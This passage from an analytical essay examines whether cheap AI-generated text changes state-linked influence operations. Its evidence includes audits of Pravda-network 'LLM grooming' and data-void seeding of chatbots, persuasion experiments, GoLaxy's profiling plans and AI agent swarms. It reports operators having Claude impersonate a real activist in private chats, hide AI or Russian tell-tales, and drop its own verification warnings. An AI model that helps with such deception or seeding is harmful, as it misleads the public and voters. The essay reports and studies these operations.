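There is also some evidence of new entrants. In Bangladesh, one person used a script called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude at a time. The script produced at least 300 false stories, most of them for videos aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved and no sign of a state client. The case is therefore not evidence about contractors, but it fits the prediction that cheap text would let individuals do work that used to require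 a team.

### The limits of attention

More articles do not necessarily mean more readers. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that the consumption of misinformation depends mostly on demand. Extra supply would spread further only if misinformation were scarce, or if many people wanted more of it than they could find, and they see no evidence for either. Much of it already goes unread. The average internet user consumes very little, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. People in that group tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they can easily find material that suits them. AI does not give people more time to read. For Simon and colleagues, the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people rather than the cost of creating content. *Generative AI and elections*, by Simon and Altay, makes a similar argument about the fear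 that AI will disrupt elections.

The cases that Anthropic published in 2026 mostly support this view. Across nine influence operations or groups of operations, most of the content Anthropic found had little or no genuine engagement. The operations that reached the widest real audiences could use state media, including radio and television stations that had listeners and viewers before anyone there used a language model.

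The argument is strongest for material that people have to seek out, such as an article on an unknown website. It is weaker for comments under a popular news story, because people who come for the story see the comments anyway. Limited attention can help an operator there. If a discussion has 40 genuine comments and someone adds 400 fake ones, most readers will stop reading before they have seen many of the genuine ones, whether or not they have any interest in propaganda. Platforms can reduce this effect by ranking comments instead of listing them in the order they were posted.

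Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Many of the recent operations targeted other countries, including Congo, Bangladesh and the Central African Republic. Their work is about misinformation, whereas an influence operation can publish accurate material under a false identity. Someone who avoids dubious websites might still read such material.

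Even if the objection is right about readers, output can still rise. An operator may overestimate the value of another thousand articles, or have a client who pays for them regardless. The objection therefore bears more on whether operators gain any influence by publishing more than on whether they will publish more.

### When machines do the reading

Chatbot seeding offers a way around the limits of human attention, because software can process far more text than people will ever read. Planted articles might end up in a model's training data, so that the model learns their claims. Researchers call this LLM (large language model) grooming. A chatbot might also find a planted article when it searches the web to answer a question, which doesn't require any influence over training.

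The best-known suspected case is the state-linked Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, later counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. Its report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, cites the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, as estimating that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day.

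Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder found that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The project inferred this from how the network looks, not from its operators' instructions, and a contractor paid per article might build a similar network.

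Axios reported that the network collects its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original. Machine translation presumably helps it cover so many languages, but it could have produced most of its enormous output by copying. It is therefore not a clear example of what cheap generated text can do either.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots with questions about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the other 18.22%, according to Gizmodo. The one-in-three figure became the standard evidence that seeding works.

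*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes it. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. For their own test, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on a single day in April 2025. They ran four instances of each chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, producing 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

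The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 citations, 14 came in response to questions borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 in response to questions the researchers had written to match very specific details in Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

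That is reasonable evidence against widespread corruption of the models' training, although 13 questions in English are a small sample. It is much weaker evidence against seeding through web searches. An operator who wanted chatbots to find planted pages would choose subjects that nobody else covered, and the study notes that people can create such data voids deliberately. Cheap text would make it practical to write about thousands of obscure subjects.

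Later audits used different questions and got very different results. A study by the British think tank Demos, reported by Euronews (2026), tested 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a state-linked organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and under EU sanctions. The Demos results below come from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), generated 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine.

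| Audit | Basis of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025, reported by Gizmodo | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims, some very obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026, reported by InternetUA | 50 narratives from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim; another 31% used it without giving its origin |
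| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, and fewer on ordinary questions |

The percentages measure different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot attributed it to the Russian government and said it was unconfirmed. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, still far higher than the rates in the two studies that found the least repetition.

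One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Russian state outlets had reported the capture, and mainstream media had no reason to report that nothing had happened, which left a data void. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and noted that it had found no independent confirmation. The sources included Sputnik and the news agency TASS, which are openly Russian, so filling the void did not require a hidden network of websites.

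Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* is the best guide to what happens when people ask models about the war in general. It has by far the largest sample, and more than half of the responses that presented the Kremlin's version also challenged it. The paper also faults earlier audits for using few questions and choosing them by unclear methods. But an average over thousands of questions can hide a high failure rate on the few where only one side has published anything. GDI's results suggest that those are the questions where seeding has a chance of working.

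Publishing large volumes of text helps an operator less once a developer knows which sites to avoid. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of one model removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions. Such a blocklist can remove millions of articles at once. Blocking sites during web searches may do less to change a model's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, such sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before, though the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. An operator loses little when some copies are blocked if the same claims are available on other sites.

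None of these audits measured how often real users ask the questions on which chatbots fail. A false answer about Volnoye can mislead only people who ask about Volnoye, and most people never will. Seeded articles can reach a chatbot without attracting human readers, but human attention still limits their influence because someone has to ask the chatbot a relevant question.

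## The case that cheap text mainly improves quality

The quality view starts from the idea that if people's attention is scarce, an operator may gain more by improving each item than by publishing more of them. Quality can mean four things here. Text can be fluent, so that it reads like the work of a native speaker. It can make a persuasive argument. It can fit a particular audience, using its slang and playing on its grievances. Finally, the account that posts the text can hold a conversation with readers who reply.

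Paid commentators who wrote for foreigners struggled with language, but the officials in Zhanggong and Hengyang did not, because they were writing for their neighbours in their own language. Their comments were dull because they had little reason to write better ones. In Taiwan, phrases that only mainlanders use gave Chinese operations away, but Wang reports in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that models now imitate Taiwanese speech. According to The Jerusalem Post, AI has also narrowed the gaps in language and cultural cues that once made Iranian campaigns easier to spot.

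Wang was on a team that interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and influencers and political consultants in India. The team found subtler uses of AI than the flood of deepfakes the Taiwanese experts had expected before the 2024 presidential election. Daepp and colleagues (2025) conclude in the team's working paper that AI was useful mainly for working across languages and media and for evading detection. Interviews can only record what people noticed, so they would miss any posts that fooled everyone.

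Lack of time was the main limit on the other two kinds of quality. People could learn to fit an audience, as when the state-linked Internet Research Agency coached its staff to sound American. But a quota of 100 comments leaves about seven minutes for each, even in a 12-hour shift, so nobody could spend long arguing with a stranger.

### Persuasive articles

The first experiment to compare a model's writing with real propaganda used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. In Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six English-language articles from covert campaigns probably linked to the Russian or Iranian state. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles on the same topic.

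They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each respondent rated four of the six main claims without reading anything, and the other two after reading an article about each. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals. When a person improved the instructions and discarded weak results, the articles were at least as persuasive as the originals. The DC Weekly survey by Wack and colleagues found no significant difference between copied and generated articles.

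These results give only limited support to the view that cheap text mainly improves quality. An operation that already employed good propagandists, or stole their work, would get articles of about the same quality for less money. Contractors with worse writers would get better articles.

### Persuasive conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later tested 19 newer models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Other participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written.

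Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than reading its message did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved opinions by about seven points and a conversation by slightly more than ten, so a short message had most of the effect of a conversation.

Personalizing the argument mattered much less. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. It also lowered accuracy. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. But the false claims did not seem to be what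 persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

The same study shows how cheap text can become better text. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They had a small open-weight model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Paying people to write twelve replies for every one sent would make little sense, but generating them with a model costs very little. A contractor would have more trouble getting the training data. The researchers used 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured, and few influence operations have anything comparable.

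*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the change in opinion, in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

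| Persuader | Change in opinion | Unrestricted AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Much of AI's advantage over experts therefore comes from the number of claims it can fit into one conversation. It would lose that advantage where people write short comments.

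But the people contractors hire, such as a freelancer earning $10 a day for posting hashtags, are usually more like the ordinary online workers than the champion debaters. Even the restricted AI changed opinions about twice as much as those workers did, although this figure is approximate because it combines results from separate experiments. The comparison is still the best experimental evidence for the quality view because it suggests that a contractor could replace cheap writers with a model and get better arguments, even in short messages.

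The effect extended to behaviour. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect. The effects on opinion also mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

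### Why a feed is different from a survey

These experiments measured what happens once someone is paying attention. The researchers recruited and paid willing participants, and the policy conversations in the first 2026 experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can skip a post in a second. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, so people may enjoy these conversations once they have started. The study didn't measure how many people would start one with a stranger on X.

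If the port campaign's accounts reply to 100,000 people and 1% of them have a proper conversation that moves their opinions by ten points, the average shift among all 100,000 is a tenth of a point. If the effect fades as quickly as in the 2026 study, about 0.015 points will remain several months later. Making the conversations 10% more persuasive would achieve as much as finding another 100 people willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same general point, that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

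In the experiments, the persuader also had the participant's undivided attention. In a public thread, other people interrupt, make jokes and post links to opposing arguments. Private messages are closer to the experiments, particularly when they seem to come from someone the reader knows.

Anthropic found one operation that worked this way. It served the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, so it shows what the technique can do but isn't an example of state contracting. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. Claude supplied all four kinds of quality at once, but the activist himself had earned the contacts' trust.

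### Local voices for state media

Most documented uses are less intimate. Anthropic banned four people who were using Claude as a newsdesk for Russian state-owned and state-funded media. These cases count as state-directed. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them, so a single story seemed to have several independent sources. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

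A second user, a contractor with links to Russia, wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. The contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented Kremlin-aligned stories as local commentary. Another user, an employee of a state-owned outlet, prepared headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least one of these went on air.

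Claude's help with regional Spanish clearly improved fluency and fit. Its other help is harder to classify because these outlets already had professional editors. Anthropic emphasises that the model let one employee produce far more than they could have alone, but that supports the volume view just as well. In one state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the warnings, which made the result worse journalism even though readers would have found it more convincing.

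In a state-directed operation in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user ran daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. The user chose the pro-Russian and anti-French messages and had Claude write them up as the work of a local station, without the formatting habits that make AI text recognisable. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale. The local style probably helped, but the station also had an FM frequency, and other local news outlets carried its material.

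### GoLaxy's promise of personal propaganda

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had more ambitious plans. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered a cache of its internal documents, which became public in August 2025, and published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*. (Brett Goldstein is not the Goldstein who ran the GPT-3 experiment.) The two researchers said the documents indicated work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but Defense One (2025) noted no public confirmation of direct government control, so the case counts as state-linked.

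The company claimed that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, could target individual social media users on the Chinese government's behalf, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Goldstein and Benson's essay, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), describes software that continually collects social media data, builds psychological profiles, and adapts content to each person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. Defense One reported that the company had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other people. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab later analysed all 399 pages of the leaked documents. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises the group's findings, which describe a system for watching Taiwanese politicians, following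 public sentiment during elections and dividing Taiwanese society.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and said that no government agency controlled it. Even if the documents describe its plans accurately, they are a company's account of its own abilities and do not show that anyone changed their mind. The experiments give some reason for doubt, since personalisation added less than half a point. However, they tested it with a short list of personal details, not years of someone's posts. They also assigned the issue in advance, whereas an operator with good profiles could choose whom to approach and what to talk about. Profiles may be more useful for that than for wording the argument.

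Other companies make similar promises. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a commercial platform for an unknown client. The platform used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, and it concentrated on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. But Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's material had spread into real communities.

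AI can also help people who already understand their audience. When pro-Iran groups circulated AI-made memes mocking Donald Trump in 2026, for example, analysts interviewed by PBS attributed the groups' grasp of American politics and culture to decades of work by Iranian propaganda institutions.

### Agents that run their own accounts

The agent campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues uncovered for the New York Times came closer to combining fit and conversation without a human writer. The longer text reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) describes the Iranian campaign, which US officials said was state-directed. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread popular memes and attacked the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026, a respectable audience for accounts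 with no human writer. The report does not show how many followers were real Americans or how they reacted.

Investigators traced two other campaigns to private Israeli companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents commented on discussions of the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A US security official said they had created thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the company told the Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that attempts to boost engagement were not very successful. IntelEye says this was defensive research and that it does not run influence campaigns. Nobody has identified a customer, if there was one, so the case is commercial with an unknown client.

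The more worrying argument is that such crude campaigns could become malicious swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines these as sets of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that a swarm could make an opinion look popular by having apparently unrelated accounts express it in many communities. People often judge an idea by how many others seem to hold it, so on this argument each post can be mediocre as long as the accounts look independent.

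Schroeder and colleagues also argue that older evidence is of little use for judging swarms. A study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but the campaign relied on human staff, who had limited time to experiment and adjust. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms of swarms depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting.

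The reported campaigns already had some of these features, such as working across platforms with little supervision. In the exiled Iranian opposition's operation, agents kept long-term memory files, which operators updated with banned words and approved sources. The Times investigation doesn't describe agents that learned from their audience's reactions, the ability that would most improve quality over time.

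Learning requires reactions to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that, with sufficient signals, swarms might run millions of small experiments comparing different versions of a message. Suppose 2% of posts in one version receive a reaction, compared with 3% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800 posts of each version.

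A thousand accounts posting ten times a day could run one such test daily. That would be useful, and more efficient methods need fewer posts, but it is still far from millions of experiments. An operation with an engaged audience could learn much faster than one still looking for its first readers.

### The International Burke Institute

This argument assumes that operators want good text. The operators behind the state-linked International Burke Institute had ChatGPT but made little use of it for the institute's main publications. Instead, they carelessly copied nearly all the articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website. The site credited Yunas Samad of Bradford University's article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at Nottingham. It attributed another article, on migration governance, to Kate Howell, an Australian food chemist whom it presented as a migration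 expert. One of the real authors was Kate Hooper, so somebody may have confused the names.

Other pages had language errors that a model could have fixed in seconds. An article about Germany called its former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties. A related Telegram channel, American Observer, posed as an American outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". One of the operators had used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture.

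For the promotional posts, the operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian, but they left signs of their origin visible on the website. Either no fluent English speaker checked the site or nobody thought the mistakes mattered.

The copied articles are less clear evidence of indifference. Real scholarship is better than most generated text, and the copied work made the institute look serious at a glance. The operators also built an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia, and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among their experts. They evidently wanted to appear authoritative, but they used other people's work and names to do it. Their official accounts still had few followers, and typical posts received few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

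### Are these just the operators who get caught?

Defenders of the quality view could argue that investigators mostly find clumsy operations and miss the good ones. This is plausible when bad language leads to the discovery, but AI companies' cases do not necessarily over-represent operators who write badly. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts, and OpenAI found the awkward English on the website later. AI companies can also see an operator's instructions, which may reveal a campaign even when its output is excellent.

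A better test would look for inauthentic accounts without relying on ones that had already been exposed. The US company Two Six Technologies did this on X, using machine-learning models to find accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material and either behaved like bots or misrepresented who ran them. Its *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares such accounts in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company did not attribute the accounts to either government, so they count as state-linked only because of their content.

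The accounts' output halved over this period. The median number of languages per pro-Russian account rose from two to six, and the share of their original posts with images more than quadrupled. The accounts posted more slowly, and more of them went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. This seems to fit the quality view much better than the volume view. However, the company inferred from the pattern of posts that the accounts used AI for translation, and changes to X or its enforcement could also have reduced their output.

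The improvement seems to have brought them few readers. In all three years, the typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every three to 50 posts. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. In 2026, 72% of this group's posts contained original content, compared with 10% across all the accounts. Original content and an audience seem to go together. However, the group already had followers, and some of its engagement came from other inauthentic accounts, so the comparison can't show which caused which.

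These findings weaken the reply without refuting it. The company's models averaged 86% precision, so about one in seven accounts they flagged did not belong in the sample. More importantly, the search excluded accounts created for a single story and accounts that discuss only another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. An operator could run an open-weight model on private machines, pose as a local voter and talk only about local issues. Neither the AI companies nor this search would be likely to find that account, which is the kind that better text would help most.

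## The case that cheap text mainly serves contractors' metrics

Running such an account is only worth the trouble to someone who cares whether local voters listen to it, and on the metrics view, many contractors have little reason to care. They need the client to approve the invoice and renew the contract, and the client usually decides by reading a report full of counts. A contractor with a language model will therefore use it mostly to raise those counts.

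This view doesn't assume fraud, since even a manager who believes in the campaign will assign staff to whatever the contract measures. It holds only if clients reward output they can count and models cut the cost of that output by more than they cut the cost of winning an audience.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have a standard model of this problem, set out by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, stronger pay for those parts draws effort away from the rest. A factory that pays by the piece but can't judge quality will get more items and worse ones. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity.

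The employer can't solve this by rewarding the unmeasured task, because it has nothing to base the reward on, so it can only weaken the reward for the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would rush, and the homeowner would lose the care and helpful advice that a contract can't specify.

In the simplest case, where the count contains no errors, their formula for the best piece rate comes down to

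p = b − k × q.

Here b is the value to the client of one more item, q is the value of an hour of work that the client can't see, and k is the number of hours of that work the contractor gives up to produce one more item.

In the imaginary port campaign, the unseen work means getting to know the readers, answering them and keeping the accounts believable. A freelancer who writes 25 comments in an eight-hour day spends about 20 minutes on each. Suppose one more comment is worth 50 cents to the ministry, an hour of unseen work is worth $3, and all 20 minutes would otherwise go to unseen work. The best piece rate is $0.50 − ⅓ × $3 = −$0.50. Since the ministry can hardly fine the agency for each comment, it should pay a flat fee with nothing per comment.

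Suppose a language model reduces the 20 minutes to ten seconds. The best rate rises to just over 49 cents, because comments now take almost no time away from other work. On these numbers cheap text removes the problem, contrary to the metrics view. But this holds only while another comment is still worth 50 cents. If the agency posts 100,000 comments under the same few news stories, the last several thousand are worth nothing to the ministry, and may do harm if they attract a platform's attention. The best rate for those comments is zero, yet a ministry that has agreed to pay 50 cents each must pay for all of them. The metrics view therefore depends partly, like the volume view, on whether extra items are worth anything.

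The freelancer's incentives change more than the ministry's. At 50 cents a comment, the freelancer earns $1.50 an hour writing by hand and $180 an hour using the model. Answering a suspicious reader earns nothing in either case, so an hour spent doing so now costs the freelancer $180 in lost income, up from $1.50.

Under a fixed quota, however, the freelancer finishes the day's 25 comments in about four minutes and could spend the rest of the day talking to readers. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who do some work without any reward because they enjoy it, and a few freelancers might. But the agency would profit more by dismissing eleven of its twelve freelancers and keeping their wages.

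Models also reduce the cost of the unseen work, since they can write replies as well as comments. But they help less with building an audience than with writing comments, because an audience depends on much more than text. Tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt did far better on a pro-Russian account with many followers than on one with few. Models can also help with the text of reports to clients. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit such reports, which is the kind of help contractors would value most if the metrics view is right.

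### What a count used to mean

The economist Charles Goodhart stated a broader version of the problem in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. People often shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

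Manheim and Garrabrant separate several ways this can happen. An imperfect measure always contains some noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest result. A relationship that held for ordinary values may fail at extreme ones. Contractors mostly create what the researchers call adversarial cases, in which someone who knows the measure and has their own goals acts to raise it.

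Before language models, 6,000 comments were decent evidence that a dozen people had spent a month on the port campaign. They had to open the news stories and at least glance at what readers were saying, so the count partly reflected the effort the ministry wanted. One person with a model can now produce the same number in about two days without reading anything, so the ministry can no longer infer from the count that anyone made that effort.

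The connection between output and influence was never strong. In Hengyang, paid commentators exceeded their target for forum replies by replying to each other. On the metrics view, language models make this old practice cheaper. The best evidence for that view would come from a contractor's own files, and two leaks from a Russian company provide some.

### The Social Design Agency and its client

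The Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm run by the political consultant Ilya Gambashidze, works under state direction. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent stated that the firm had worked since at least 2022 under the "direction and control" of Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that supports President Vladimir Putin. The agent named Sergei Kiriyenko, the office's first deputy chief of staff, as the official mainly responsible. The affidavit had to show probable cause for seizing 32 domains, a lower standard than proof at a trial, but the agent relied on the firm's own records, including notes from strategy meetings with Kiriyenko and his colleagues. Gambashidze took notes on at least 20 meetings with the administration in a single year.

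Its best-known campaign is Doppelganger, which began in 2022. According to the Justice Department, the agency and two partner organisations, Structura and ANO Dialog, registered addresses such as washingtonpost.pm and filled them with pages that looked like real newspapers. They also invented news brands. Fake profiles posted links to the pages in comments. Influencers and paid advertisements, some made with AI tools, brought in more visitors.

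Doppelganger was only part of the agency's work. The security company Recorded Future (2024) found that the agency had also been running Operation Undercut, a campaign with separate accounts and infrastructure, since at least December 2023. LiberoReporter (2025) summarises a Swedish study that treats the cloned newspapers as one delivery technique among many.

Writers on the campaign's news sites also had targets. A former Dialog writer, who had studied at MGIMO, Moscow's university for diplomats, described the work anonymously to Ulyanova in *The Return of the "Doppelganger"*. Translators earned 80,000 rubles a month and writers 100,000 to 120,000, in cash. They had weekly quotas, and each had to cover 14 or 15 assigned topics a month. He said most of his colleagues found the assignments absurd and stayed for the money.

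Some of the topics he had saved match the agency's leaked documents, which supports his account, but his figures are hard to reconcile. He recalled producing three to five articles a day and about 150 in total, which would take at most ten weeks, but he seems to have stayed much longer. He also said that the manager who issued the topics tracked views, so somebody was monitoring more than the number of articles. A writer could earn another 15,000 to 20,000 rubles for arranging an interview with a fringe expert, which a model could not have done alone.

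### Comments, memes and opinion polls

In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists in Germany and Estonia thousands of the agency's files, saying that hackers had broken into the agency. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) cites a report in which the agency claimed to have generated 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year. The agency also reported 39,899 "content units" of other social media output, including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes or other images.

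The first figure is about 280,000 comments a day. The agency's eight commentators cannot have written that many, so if the comments existed, its bots must have posted nearly all of them. At that rate, one company would have posted more than 100 million comments a year, almost a quarter of the widely quoted estimate for the whole Chinese government. Nobody outside the agency has confirmed the number, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the comments.

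Individual projects had more believable quotas. One project for Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. Another, aimed at Ukrainians, required 300 comments a day. Laine and Morozova also found instructions for the comment writers, such as a request for a 400-character comment in the voice of a 38-year-old American woman who wants to cut military aid to Ukraine and Israel. The German and Polish versions also specified a 38-year-old woman. Any of these instructions would work unchanged as a prompt for a language model.

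The agency also promoted itself with numbers, advertising 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks in the captions of a video that features Gambashidze and appears to be for potential partners.

But the client also had information besides counts of output. One of the leaked documents lists key performance indicators based on opinion polls. The German project would count as a success if the far-right Alternative for Germany reached 20% in the polls and 55% of Germans were unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory. For France, the targets were 20% for the National Rally and more than 44% unwilling to make sacrifices for Ukraine.

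This counts against a simple version of the metrics view, in which the client looks only at the number of comments. These indicators measure roughly what the Kremlin wanted, but many other things affect them too. Support for Alternative for Germany depends on immigration, prices and the performance of the government in Berlin, so a poll could not show how much the agency had contributed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the client should tie very little pay to a measure this noisy, because it would mostly be paying for luck.

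After far-right parties gained seats in the European Parliament in June 2024, the agency's staff took credit, reporting "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". In the same document, they warned that such gains might not help Russia, since Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, supported Ukraine and Marine Le Pen had publicly applauded President Zelensky. The staff were willing to give the client unwelcome news about politics, but not about the campaign's effect.

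Clicks on the campaign's Meta advertisements provide a limited outside measure of its reach. According to CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), more than 8,000 advertisements produced about 123,000 clicks in the European Union, or roughly 15 each. A click does not show that anybody read the page, but it is much better evidence of reach than a bot's comment.

### Debunkings as results

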